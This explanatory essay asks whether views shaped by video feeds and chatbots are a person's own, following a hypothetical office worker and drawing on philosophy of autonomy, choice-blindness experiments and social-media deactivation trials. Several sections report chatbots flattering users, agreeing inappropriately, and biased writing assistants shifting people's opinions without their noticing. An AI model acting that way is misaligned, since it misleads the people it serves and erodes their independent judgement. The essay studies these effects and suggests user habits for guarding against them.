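Suppose Marta and her colleague Ines have both decided that office work is a waste of a life. Over a year, Ines read arguments on several sides, talked to two people who had quit and one who had come back, and took a month of unpaid leave to see what she missed. Marta spent the same year watching clips about quitting and discussing them with a chatbot that usually agreed with her. Both women have thought about their new view, stand by it, and would give much the same reasons for it.

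Frankfurt holds that a want is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection, so both women meet his test. But most of the examples Marta reflected on came from the clips, and she did much of the reflecting with the chatbot. If the clips and the chatbot also changed the standards she uses to judge her view, her endorsement is weak evidence that the view is her own.

### How the main accounts judge Marta and Ines

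One answer is to look at how a person's values and desires formed. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, counts values as authentic only if their causal history is free of coercion and manipulation. The philosopher John Christman lets the person judge that history. In the version of his account that Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, someone is autonomous with respect to a desire only if she didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended. Christman's later version requires that she wouldn't feel alienated from the desire after sustained, undistorted reflection on how she came to have it.

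Ines would look back on her year and be content. Suppose Marta saw a log of hers, with two thousand clips about quitting, nearly all shown to her because she had watched similar ones to the end, and almost none from people who like their jobs. If she were appalled, then by Christman's test the view would not be her own, which seems right. But she might say that the app had opened her eyes. She would then pass the test unless the year had distorted how she reflects on it, and that is what she needs to find out. Hardly anyone gets to see such a log, either. The test is better as a definition of autonomy than as a way for Marta to check whether she has it.

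A test based on endorsement may also fail people whose views are their own. Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that theories based on endorsement have trouble accounting for people who are alienated from attitudes that are authentically theirs. If Ines grew up in a family that prized steady work, she might feel ashamed of wanting to leave her job even after a year of careful thought.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described how people's preferences adapt to their circumstances. The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. His taste has changed to suit what he can get, without his choosing to change it. One way to detect this kind of change is to see whether it reverses when the person can have what was out of reach. Suppose Marta hoped for a transfer to a better team, and began to despise office work soon after her manager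 refused it. If she would eagerly accept the transfer today, her contempt is probably an adaptation. Ines, after a similar disappointment, might conclude that she cared too much about promotion and deliberately train herself to care less. Elster thought that adjusting on purpose was compatible with autonomy.

A feed can encourage this kind of adaptation without removing any options, because Marta is unlikely to consider a job that she never sees anyone enjoying. But Elster's account only partly fits her case, because it is mostly about people giving up wants they already had, and the clips mainly gave her a new one.

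*Autonomy and History* discusses Mikhail Valdman's proposal that a desire is autonomous, whatever its origins, if and only if the person has deliberately decided that it is worth keeping and acting on. Marta has done that with the chatbot's help, so the proposal doesn't solve the endorsement problem. The paper objects that Valdman's condition and the demand for proper origins are both too strict, since many autonomous desires don't meet them. Marta's love of her library is a plausible example, because she picked it up as a small child and never deliberately decided whether to keep it.

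The remaining accounts look at what a person can do now. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* describes an approach in which governing oneself always depends on the capacity to do so well. Suppose a former colleague who quit two years ago tells both women that she misses the company and has spent her savings. Ines asks what went wrong and goes back over her own plans. If Marta does the same, her view is under her control even though it came from a feed, but not if she can only repeat lines from the clips. This test seems the most useful, partly because Marta could try it. Its weakness is that she responds to reasons as she sees them, and a year of clips may have changed whom she is willing to believe.

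### An endless series of checks

A sceptic can raise the endorsement problem again at every level. Marta can check her wants against her values, but the feed may have shaped her values. She can ask where her values came from, but the feed may have shaped her idea of what counts as a bad origin. Any standard she uses is one she already holds, so she can ask whether the feed shaped that too.

This objection confuses whether Marta's view is her own with whether she can prove that it is. A person may respond well to reasons without being able to show that she does, just as most people with good eyesight have never measured it. The regress therefore shows at most that Marta can't prove her view is her own.

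Marta also doesn't need to check everything at once. A year of clips about quitting probably hasn't affected her arithmetic or her memory of how she felt when she left her last job. She can test her new view against these, and if she has reason to doubt them, she can test them against something else. This won't make her certain, but people aren't certain of most of their other beliefs either. The reply fails only if the influence has reached everything she could check with, which seems more likely in a cult than with a video app.

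The best way to check a judgement that may have been shaped is to compare it with something the influence didn't reach. Someone who distrusts her bathroom scales won't learn much by stepping on them again, but she can use the scales at the gym.

### Defending choices one never made

Psychologists have long had evidence that people are bad at knowing why they choose things. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and people instead cited differences that didn't exist.

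In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly replace what a person chose with an alternative. In the original experiment, published by Johansson and colleagues in 2005, people looked at photographs of two faces and picked the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. They objected only 13% of the time. Otherwise, they usually gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

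Later experiments used the same trick on political opinions (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, and Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*). Wu tried it on chatbot answers, and Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025, *Restoring sight in choice blindness*) tried it on pictures. How often people objected varied widely.

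| Experiment | What people had chosen | Altered choices they objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | The more attractive of two faces | 13% |
| Hall and colleagues | Answers to a political survey | At most 22% |
| Strandberg and colleagues | Agreement with political statements | 48% and 50% in two experiments |
| Wu | The better of two AI answers | 9% |
| Grassi and colleagues | The more beautiful of two colour photographs | 56% |
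| Grassi and colleagues | The more attractive of two faces | 60% |

In Wu's experiment, one person preferred an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. After the swap, they praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". Developers train chatbots on judgements like these.

We learn most about lasting opinions from the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues. They asked 140 people, and then another 232, to rate their agreement with 12 political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. The software moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. An experimenter then went over these and two unaltered answers with each person, asking half the participants only to confirm their answers and the other half to explain them as well.

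In a new survey a few minutes later, people's opinions had moved about 12 points further towards the false answer on altered statements than on unaltered ones. After a week, the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. People were more likely to correct an alteration if they held a strong opinion, felt sure of it, or did well on a short test of reflective reasoning. Being more involved in politics made no difference.

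Strandberg and colleagues conclude that arguing for a false answer strengthens its effect. People who accepted an altered answer moved about 10 points more if they had explained it. But the explaining group also corrected somewhat more of the altered answers, so those who still accepted them may have had weaker opinions to begin with. Across all altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points, which could be due to chance.

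### Noticing and keeping quiet

Grassi and colleagues suspected that many people notice the swap but don't mention it. They tested 64 people and afterwards asked them to identify the swapped pairs. In the photograph experiment, people had objected to 56% of the swaps at the time but could later identify 84%. Up to 80% of participants had noticed at least one swap without saying so. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others assumed the swaps were part of the experiment.

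With faces, people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, perhaps because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Earlier experiments therefore probably exaggerated choice blindness, but the paper doesn't show that it never happens. A later memory test is also an indirect measure of what someone noticed at the time.

Critics have also said that the political opinions in these experiments are so shallow that people answer almost at random. The Lund University team that ran many of the experiments replies that altered opinions persist over time (Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, *How to change the opinion on opinion change*). This persistence counts against random answering, but it fits equally well with people noticing the false answer, deciding they could live with it, and sticking to it.

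These experiments show that being able to defend a view is poor evidence of having reached it oneself. Marta's reasons for despising office work might be good ones, but she could have produced them whether she reached that view herself or her feed led her to it. The experiments don't show that feeds can reverse people's opinions, because they altered people's survey answers, which feeds don't do.

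### Do people notice a biased assistant?

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that in Jakesch's experiment, people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people without one. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a follow-up by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, tested whether people notice. In two experiments with 2,582 people, the opinions participants reported afterwards moved towards the assistant's position. Most were unaware that its suggestions were biased or had influenced them.

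The assistant shifted people's opinions more than reading its suggestions as static text did, so part of the effect came from people working the biased points into their own writing. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a warning did help users discount what a flattering chatbot told them. But simulated users can calculate how much to discount, while a real person who accepts that the assistant is biased may still not know which of her thoughts came from it.

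In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), students wrote essays containing career recommendations with a gender-biased assistant, a neutral one or none. The biased assistant made essays about women markedly less "agentic" (roughly, showing less initiative) but didn't change essays about men. No student using either assistant reported noticing anything unusual, and those with the biased one thought it had influenced their recommendations slightly less than those with the neutral one did. Each group had only about 40 students. The neutral assistant reduced stereotyping compared with having no AI, so an unnoticed influence can also correct a bias people already have.

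Telling people about an influence may not make them reject it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI help. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs had AI help thought the writers sounded more opinionated and more competent when they had used it. The writers objected to many of these distortions, but they preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about them. They may have reasonably decided that better prose was worth the distortion, in which case they would count as autonomous on Christman's test. Or they may have found it hard to go back to their own clumsier version.

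These experiments cover one piece of writing on one day. Noticing a change over a year is probably harder, because Marta can't compare herself with who she would have been without the feed. *When AI shapes our choices without us noticing*, a conceptual essay with no data, suggests that personalisation widens the gap between how much control people feel they have and how much they actually have. Nobody seems to have measured that gap in ordinary users over months.

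### Taking a chatbot's words for one's own

Marta tells a chatbot that she dreads Mondays and that it has something to do with how her manager talks to her. It replies that she seems to have outgrown a workplace that doesn't respect her. "Yes, exactly," she writes, and the next day she tells her sister that she has outgrown the place. Perhaps that is what she meant, or perhaps she was embarrassed about a mistake her manager had pointed out and found it much more comfortable to say she had outgrown the place.

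*Epistemic Autonomy & LLM-Enhanced Deliberation* (2026) describes this as the risk of accepting someone else's phrasing too early as the true expression of one's own thought. Repetition may increase that risk, because people tend to find familiar statements more believable. The chatbot may use "outgrown" again next week, especially if it has saved the word in a note about her.

Something similar happens when people write. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people using an opinionated assistant moved from searching their memory for ideas to evaluating and expanding on the assistant's. They still made decisions about every sentence, which may be why the result feels like their own work. But someone who only evaluates suggestions is unlikely to think of an idea the assistant left out.

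Friends, novelists and therapists also give people words for what they feel, and this often helps. A chatbot can do the same, and according to the conference paper, talking to one may help people appreciate relevant reasons more fully. The paper suggests that whether it helps depends partly on conceptual abilities, such as telling similar ideas apart. By that standard, Marta has only agreed with the word "outgrown" if she has never considered "bored", "frightened" or "embarrassed", and she has made it her own if she can say why it fits better than those words.

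### Missing voices and distrusted voices

If Marta can't settle the matter by introspection, she needs to hear from someone else, and whether that helps depends on what has gone wrong. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. An epistemic bubble leaves out relevant voices, sometimes by accident. People in an echo chamber may hear outside voices but have learned to distrust them.

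Marta is in a bubble if her feed never shows her anyone who likes office work. Dinner with an accountant who enjoys the job could be enough to end it. But suppose the clips have also led her to believe that people who warn against quitting are jealous of anyone brave enough to leave. When her sister warns her, the warning fits what she expected, so she dismisses it and trusts the clips more than before. Exposure to other views can therefore cure a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber.

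Nguyen's real-life example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child-trafficking ring in a Washington pizza restaurant. A believer named Edgar Welch went there with a rifle, found no children and surrendered. Members of the online forum where he had read about it decided he was a paid actor.

Nguyen points out that evidence that people see news from both sides counts against bubbles but not against echo chambers. One example is the Facebook finding that the median user got 15% of her content from the other side. A recommender system can easily create a bubble by leaving things out. Nguyen thinks people usually build echo chambers deliberately, to gain or keep power. A feed could still help an echo chamber grow if attacks on outsiders hold users' attention.

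It can be very hard for people to see from within that they are making the mistake of distrusting outsiders merely because they are outsiders. There can be good reasons to distrust most people, though, as Nguyen says there were for an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany. Nguyen also imagines a teenager who grew up in an echo chamber. She investigates new sources energetically and judges them by everything she knows, but what she knows came from the echo chamber, so her efforts lead her further astray. She would still do well on many tests of whether a person responds to reasons.

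Derek Black, the son of a neo-Nazi, was a young star of white nationalist radio when he went to college. Most students shunned him, but Matthew Stevenson, who was Jewish, began inviting him to Shabbat dinners and gradually won his trust. Black eventually left the movement and spent years rebuilding his beliefs about the world. Nguyen takes this to show that people need trust before evidence can change their minds. This is only one case, and Nguyen admits that we don't yet know how to build such trust reliably.

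### What an outside perspective must be

An outside perspective has to come from a source that the system didn't select, that can disagree, and that the person trusts enough to hear. Some arithmetic helps show why each condition matters. Suppose Marta is initially 50% confident that quitting is a good plan. The numbers in the middle columns are invented, and the last column follows from the rules of probability.

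| What Marta hears | Chance of hearing it if the plan is good | Chance of hearing it if the plan is bad | Her confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her sister approves | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Her sister disapproves | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Ten clips in her feed praise quitting | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| A friend who approves of everything approves | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Her sister disapproves, and Marta believes she envies good plans | 90% | 60% | 60% |

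**Independent selection.** The ten clips should not change Marta's confidence, because the feed would have shown them to her whether or not quitting was wise. Nguyen makes the same point about someone who chooses his advisers because they believe in the Paleo diet. Their agreement should count for much less because he picked them for it, even if each of them reached that view independently. Selection can also make opposing views look weaker than they are. If the feed shows Marta the defenders of office life who annoy her most, she may conclude that the other side has no good arguments.

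**The ability to disagree.** The friend is outside the feed, but she would have approved anyway, so Marta learns nothing from her approval. A chatbot that nearly always takes its user's side is not much better. Even if Marta asked it to argue against quitting, it would still choose which objections she heard.

Marta needs **enough trust** in her sister to treat her disapproval as a warning. In the last row, the disapproval reaches Marta and comes from an independent person who is free to disagree, but it makes her more confident because she believes her sister is envious. To take it as a warning, Marta only has to think that her sister is more likely to object to a bad plan than to a good one.

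All three conditions are matters of degree. A second chatbot from another company is partly independent of the first, but if both companies trained their chatbots on users' approval, the two may flatter her in the same way. A source that meets the conditions can also be wrong. Her sister could be independent, frank and trusted but still misjudge the job market.

### The objection that no view is from nowhere

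Marta's sister may value security because their parents were once short of money, and somebody edits the newspaper she reads. Nobody judges from a neutral position, so it can seem arbitrary to call her view "outside" and the feed's influence a distortion.

An outside perspective can be biased, as long as it comes from outside the system Marta wants to check. Her sister's mistakes probably come from their childhood, while the feed's come from what keeps people watching. Because the causes differ, each source can reveal some of the other's mistakes, so the two together can be more useful than two sources with the same bias.

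Autonomy also doesn't require Marta to rebuild her beliefs from nothing. Descartes tried to throw out everything he had learned and keep only what he could be certain of. Nguyen thinks this is impossible, because people depend on one another for most of what they know. Almost nobody can check for themselves that an antibiotic works, for example. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of autonomy have mostly tried to show that people can depend on others and still govern themselves.

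A stronger form of the objection is that independent opinions could become rare. If Marta's feed and her sister's rank posts in the same way, and both women ask the same chatbot about their jobs, their opinions may seem independent but reflect the same influence. Marta would then learn less from her sister agreeing with her, and could not easily tell how much less. She could still check her judgement in other ways, such as by looking at her bank balance or taking a month of unpaid leave, as Ines did.

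## What can individuals do to keep an outside perspective?

Several habits help, mostly by small amounts. People who leave Facebook for a few weeks feel slightly better and use it less afterwards, though they also know less about the news. People who watch news from the other political side learn things their usual channel left out. Unfollowing a few extreme accounts has improved people's feelings about political opponents for at least six months. The evidence for habits for using chatbots is weaker, because researchers have mostly measured how chatbots respond rather than the effects on users' judgement.

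### Leaving for a few weeks

A group of economists ran the largest experiments on quitting social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would want to stay off the site for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The researchers took the 61% who wanted less than $102, paid a random group of them to deactivate their accounts, and compared that group with the rest.

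*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports a bigger trial, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid everyone to deactivate their accounts for one week, and a random 27% to stay off for six. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) covers the same people's mood. The table shows the Facebook results, with every row except the last in standard deviations.

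| Outcome | Four weeks off in 2018 | Six weeks off in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of recent news | −0.19 | −0.10 |
| Polarisation on policy issues | −0.10 | No detectable effect |
| Hostility towards the other party | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Well-being or mood | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Time on Facebook afterwards | 22% lower | 23% lower |

The drop in news knowledge matters most for an outside perspective. In 2018 the people who left Facebook didn't turn to other news sources, and they spent 15% less time on news overall. In 2020 those who left were less likely to know that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. They were also less likely to believe that people had cast millions of fraudulent ballots, although the overall improvement in spotting false stories could be due to chance. If Marta gave up her news feed for a month without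 replacing it, she would probably hear fewer false claims about the library, but also fewer true ones.

She might also just open a different app. People in the 2018 trial reported spending the extra hour a day on things like watching television alone and seeing friends and family. In the 2020 trial, which tracked some people's phones, other apps took up most of the time they saved on Facebook and all of the time they saved on Instagram.

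A break gave some people a slightly different view of the platform. Those who left Facebook in 2020 came back trusting its political information a little less (0.04 standard deviations), and those who left Instagram became more wary of it. Allcott and colleagues suggest that time away made people notice how much poor information they had been seeing. About 80% of those who left in 2018 said the break had been good for them.

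The two trials disagree about whether leaving makes people's opinions less polarised. One possible reason is that political news was everywhere before the 2020 presidential election, so leaving Facebook hardly reduced how much of it people met. (A break may also come too late to undo what a feed has already done, as the experiment on X suggested.)

Reason (2025) reports the objection that the mood questions aren't clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety. A more serious problem is that fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the experiment, and the researchers urge caution for this reason. Someone who will leave Facebook for $25 a week may depend on it less than most users do. Nearly all the evidence also comes from the United States. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-week trial in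 23 countries. More than 8,000 people are expected to take part, and data collection runs through 2026.

Taking a break from chatbots may work differently. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks went on to report feeling more autonomous and more competent than the comparison group, by about 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. This is one of the few results on autonomy itself, but it's shaky. The difference wasn't significant at the end of the break. It emerged only two weeks after people could use AI again, when 442 of the original 625 participants were still responding. Like other questionnaires about autonomy, this one also can't detect influence that people haven't noticed.

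### Watching and following the other side

In September 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, to watch its more liberal rival CNN. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, describes the 763 participants as mostly strong conservatives who watched about 14 hours of Fox a week in prime time. The researchers offered 304 of them $15 an hour to switch, and this group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week for nearly four weeks. They had to pass quizzes to be paid, and according to Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, they got an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions right.

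They remained conservative, but some of their views changed. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that they were 6 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to think that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. Their rating of Donald Trump fell by about 3 points on a feeling thermometer. Their attitudes to policing, climate change and race hardly changed.

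The most interesting change was that the switchers became more likely to say Fox wouldn't discuss it if Trump did something bad. People can't easily discover this by watching one channel more carefully, because nothing on the screen shows which stories the producers left out. Similarly, what Marta would most need to know about her video feed is that it never shows her anyone who likes office work.

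*Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the version published in 2025, contrasts the result with the theory that unwelcome information makes people dig in. The result also bears on the worry about echo chambers, since the Fox viewers had heard for years that CNN was dishonest and still learned from it. Peterson and Kagalwala, in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, argue that people judge the other side's outlets by inaccurate stereotypes, and that seeing those outlets can improve their opinion of them. The Fox viewers didn't like CNN any better after a month of watching it, but they could use its information without trusting it much.

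Two months after the payments stopped, most of the participants had gone back to Fox, and most of the changes in their opinions seemed to have faded, although Kalla called the later data inconclusive. Truth or Fiction quotes the researchers as noting that the effects may not apply to people who wouldn't accept money to watch another network. Nobody had told the participants to stop watching Fox, so some may have recorded it for later.

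Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, tested a much easier step, which was following news outlets on Facebook. In early 2018, 37,494 American Facebook users took a survey, and at the end some of them could follow up to four liberal or four conservative outlets with one click each. They weren't paid to do so. Of those offered outlets from the other side, 48% followed at least one. Over the next two weeks, visits to those outlets' websites rose by 79%, from a low base of 1.7 visits per person.

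Two months later, people who had accepted outlets from the other side felt slightly less hostile to the other party than people who had accepted outlets from their own side. The gap between their feelings towards the two parties was about one degree smaller on the 100-degree scale, but their political opinions hadn't changed.

The effect was smaller than among the Fox viewers, but following the new outlets took almost no effort, and the habit lasted better. Few people unfollowed the outlets within two weeks, and participants still reported seeing more of them after two months. People have to decide to watch CNN every evening, while posts from an outlet they follow keep appearing until they unfollow it.

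Even after someone follows an outlet, the feed's algorithm still controls how often its posts appear. People offered opposing outlets saw 31 extra posts from them in two weeks, while people offered like-minded outlets saw 64. Some of the gap arose because fewer people followed the opposing outlets, but Levy found that Facebook's algorithm also showed fewer of the posts to those who did. If Marta wants to read the local paper's coverage of the library, she would do better to bookmark the paper's website than to follow its page.

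### Unfollowing and ignoring

On X, much of the algorithm's influence seemed to last because people kept following the accounts it had introduced them to, so unfollowing some of those accounts is an obvious thing to try. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 people, in which researchers paid X users to unfollow highly partisan influencers. Their feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5% compared with the control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. They also engaged with more accurate news and were happier with their feeds, and they didn't use the platform any less.

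This may be the most promising result in the section, because unfollowing takes willpower only once and users keep the parts of the platform they enjoy. But the experiments used accounts that researchers had identified as hyperpartisan. If Marta chose for herself, she might unfollow whoever annoyed her, including the one councillor who was explaining the roof repairs.

A related skill is deliberate ignoring, which means choosing to give low-quality material no attention, not even to argue with it. Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic version in *The Elite Effect*. A phone app hid posts by political leaders from some X users' timelines, and for others it also hid posts that mentioned those leaders. Both groups saw less low-credibility and highly partisan material. But the app hid the posts automatically, and scrolling past an outrageous post unaided is harder.

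### Checking a claim

Suppose Marta lands on the website of a group called Neighbours for a Modern Library, which wants the old building closed. The site looks professional and has a page of references. She could study it closely, or she could try lateral reading, which means leaving the site straight away and opening a new tab to find out who is behind the group. If a local reporter has found that a property company pays for the site, Marta will learn more from one search than from an hour with the references.

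The idea of leaving an unfamiliar website to see what others say about it comes from Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, who watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate such sites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and judge it by features that anyone can fake, such as its logo and domain name. The fact-checkers quickly left to check other sources, and they reached better conclusions in much less time.

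Lateral reading gives people an outside perspective almost by definition, though search engines also rank what they show. It works best for checking sources and single claims. Nobody could check every claim in a long chatbot conversation this way, and it doesn't help people much in judging their own wants. Marta can look up who made a clip about quitting, but she can't find out by searching whether she would be happier if she quit.

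Another approach is to teach people about manipulation techniques before they encounter them. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short YouTube video adverts that each explained one technique, either emotionally manipulative language or a false choice between two options. About a day later, viewers recognised the techniques in a test question roughly 5% more often than people who hadn't seen the videos. But people can recognise a technique and still be swayed by it. Telling people that their writing assistant was biased didn't protect their opinions, perhaps because a bias spread over many reasonable suggestions has no single trick to spot. And neither kind of training would help Marta much if her feed showed her true stories, but only about happy people who quit.

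### Binding oneself

A commitment device is something a person sets up now to make a later choice harder. Marta might set a daily limit on the video app and let her sister choose the passcode. Her sister's help matters because when Marta is scrolling at one in the morning, she will want something different from what she wanted when she set the limit at breakfast.

Telling people to cut down on social media doesn't seem to work. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes four studies that tried to repeat an influential 2018 result. The first three involved 644 iPhone users under 30, who had been averaging nearly three hours of social media a day. Researchers asked some of them to limit their use, generally to 30 minutes a day, for three weeks. Of those given a limit who provided later data, only 10% stayed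 under 30 minutes a day in even one week. The fourth study, with 229 people, raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders, but more than half of those given the limit didn't meet it on any of the 21 days, and only two people met it every day.

Their well-being didn't improve, and neither did their sense of autonomy, which the first three studies also measured. But hardly anyone cut back much, so the studies provide little evidence about what cutting back would do.

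The researchers also chose these limits, and limits that people choose for themselves seem to do better. Lena Song and two of the economists behind the Facebook trials found in 2022 that people who could set limits on their future screen time used their phones substantially less. They estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Setting a limit and keeping to it is better evidence of a second-order desire than ticking a box that says one would like to scroll less. The Facebook users who left for four weeks in 2018 were also more likely than others to click on an email about tools for limiting their use, so a break may help people notice such a desire or act on it.

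In 2018, the median Facebook user wanted $100 to stay off it for four weeks. After a four-week break, most people said it had done them good, but they lowered their price for another four weeks by at most 14%. They may have wanted Facebook while wishing they didn't. But they may also have valued it for things that a well-being survey doesn't measure, such as finding out that a cousin has had a baby.

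Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, also notes that people would pay far less to use social media than they would demand to give it up. He thinks this may be because many of them feel they are wasting their time. That could be right, but the gap alone doesn't show it, because people also ask more for a coffee mug they own than they would pay for the same mug in a shop.

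People can hide parts of a site instead of quitting it. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) describes browser extensions that remove Facebook's news feed or hide the number of likes, and leave the rest of the site unchanged. With the feed removed, Marta could still use the library campaign's group page without seeing ranked posts first.

### Asking a chatbot more carefully

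The best-supported habit is to sound undecided when asking an AI model for advice. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models were less than half as likely to agree inappropriately when the user seemed open to disagreement. Marta would do better to ask "What should I consider before leaving my job?" than "I'm right to leave, aren't I?"

Starting a new session with memory turned off should also help, because a saved profile made every model in those tests more agreeable, some only slightly and others a lot. The chatbot still needs to know about Marta's savings and lease to give useful advice, but she could type in those facts again and leave out the note that she finds her manager difficult.

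She can also ask for the strongest case against her plan. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together when the chatbot gave more opposing arguments. But participants weren't assigned to ask for those arguments, so the experiment didn't test this habit directly.

People can present a question to a chatbot as someone else's. This advice is plausible, but it is based on how the models behave rather than on trials of people's decisions. A chatbot can favour its user only if the prompt reveals which person that is. Marta could describe the argument with her manager in two fresh sessions, once as herself and once as if she were the manager. If the chatbot sides with the narrator both times, its answers depend on who is narrating and don't help her judge the argument. This works only if she can describe the manager's side fairly, and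 trying to do so may be more useful than either answer.

Writing down her own view before asking is also only plausible advice, but there are good reasons for it. People in the choice-blindness experiments often defended answers they had never given, and a dated note would at least show Marta what she thought in March. She would also have put her view in her own words before reading the chatbot's "outgrown". Everyone in Conlon and Schwardmann's study stated a leaning first, and the chatbot still moved them away from it, so writing a view down doesn't necessarily make people cling to it. She should keep the note out of the chat, where the chatbot could simply agree with it.

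Comparing several chatbots is less useful than it sounds, because they can make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three chatbots would approve a bad plan half the time. If their mistakes were independent, all three would approve it only one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so three approvals would be useful evidence that a plan was sound. If they always made the same mistakes, all three would approve it half the time, and the second and third answers would add nothing.

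Real chatbots are somewhere in between, and probably closer to the second case on questions like Marta's. Every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favoured the user's leaning. Different chatbots also make some of the same factual errors. In 2025 Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the chatbots disagree, though, at least one of them is wrong or has left something out, so Marta has good reason to look further.

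### Keeping people who can disagree

On Facebook, friends are a more varied source of news than the pages people follow. Levy measured how much liberals and conservatives visited different news sites, on a scale where a higher number means more separation. The figure was 0.14 for sites people reached without Facebook, 0.18 for links shared by their Facebook friends, and 0.43 for links from pages they followed. People seem to choose news outlets for their politics much more than they choose friends that way. The figures come from a fairly small group of American Facebook users who installed a browser extension, and they measure which sites people visited, not whether anyone changed their mind.

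In a trial by Zhao and colleagues, some of the people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks turned to friends, family or colleagues instead, though only about 8% of those who wrote about the experience mentioned it. They asked for recipes and brainstormed with colleagues. Small requests like these may not be much of a check on anyone's judgement, but they help to keep a friendship going, which makes it easier to ask a friend harder questions, such as whether you have treated somebody badly.

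The strongest evidence on the effects of talking with people who disagree comes from organised events. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 registered American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five major political issues. The participants' policy views and feelings about the other party became much less polarised than those of a group that stayed at home. However, the organisers had provided briefing materials and moderators, and had made sure that people with different views took part. When people who agree talk among themselves, they often become more extreme. An online group for people who want to quit office work would probably make Marta surer of her plan, however thoughtful its members are.

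For a personal decision, she could do a rough version of this with three people, such as her sister, the colleague who misses the company, and someone who quit and is glad. It would help to ask each of them separately, before telling them which way she leans, because friends flatter too, and they do so more easily once they know which choice to praise.

### What it costs, and who pays

Most of these results depended on payments or a research team. The Fox viewers earned about $87 a week for watching CNN (5.8 hours at $15 an hour), and most stopped watching when the payments ended. Other researchers paid people to leave Facebook, give up ChatGPT or unfollow influencers. The effects are real, but few people would do all this unpaid. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media has power partly because "its consumers don't want to watch alternatives".

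Acting alone also has disadvantages that willpower can't reduce. Sunstein concludes that many people use social media because others do, and that many know they would be better off if use fell. If the library campaign organises on Facebook, Marta will find it hard to help save the library after leaving the platform to protect her judgement. In the 2020 trial, people who left Facebook participated less in politics, mainly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions.

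Keeping an outside perspective is also harder for some people than for others. Marta has a sister who tells her the truth, six months' savings and enough free evenings to read the council's minutes. Someone with two jobs and no close friends has less time to check anything and fewer people to ask, and may be relying on a companion app for that reason. People in that position most need to hear from those who disagree with them, but are least able to follow advice to consult them.

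Individuals should keep some of the burden, because a person who never questions anything isn't governing her own beliefs, however good her sources are. But the company behind Marta's video app can see that her clips have moved from cooking to quitting, and she can't. It could add one feature that tells all its users about such changes, so that they don't each have to keep a diary of what they watch.

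## Which design choices help users judge for themselves?

The best evidence is for AI assistants that make people think before they see an answer, or that offer hints and questions instead of verdicts. These designs have improved people's judgement in experiments, mostly on tasks with a correct answer, but users tend to like them less. Feed controls do little unless something prompts people to use them, and alternative rankings have had small effects. There is very little evidence on safer designs for AI companions.

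### Controls that come to the user

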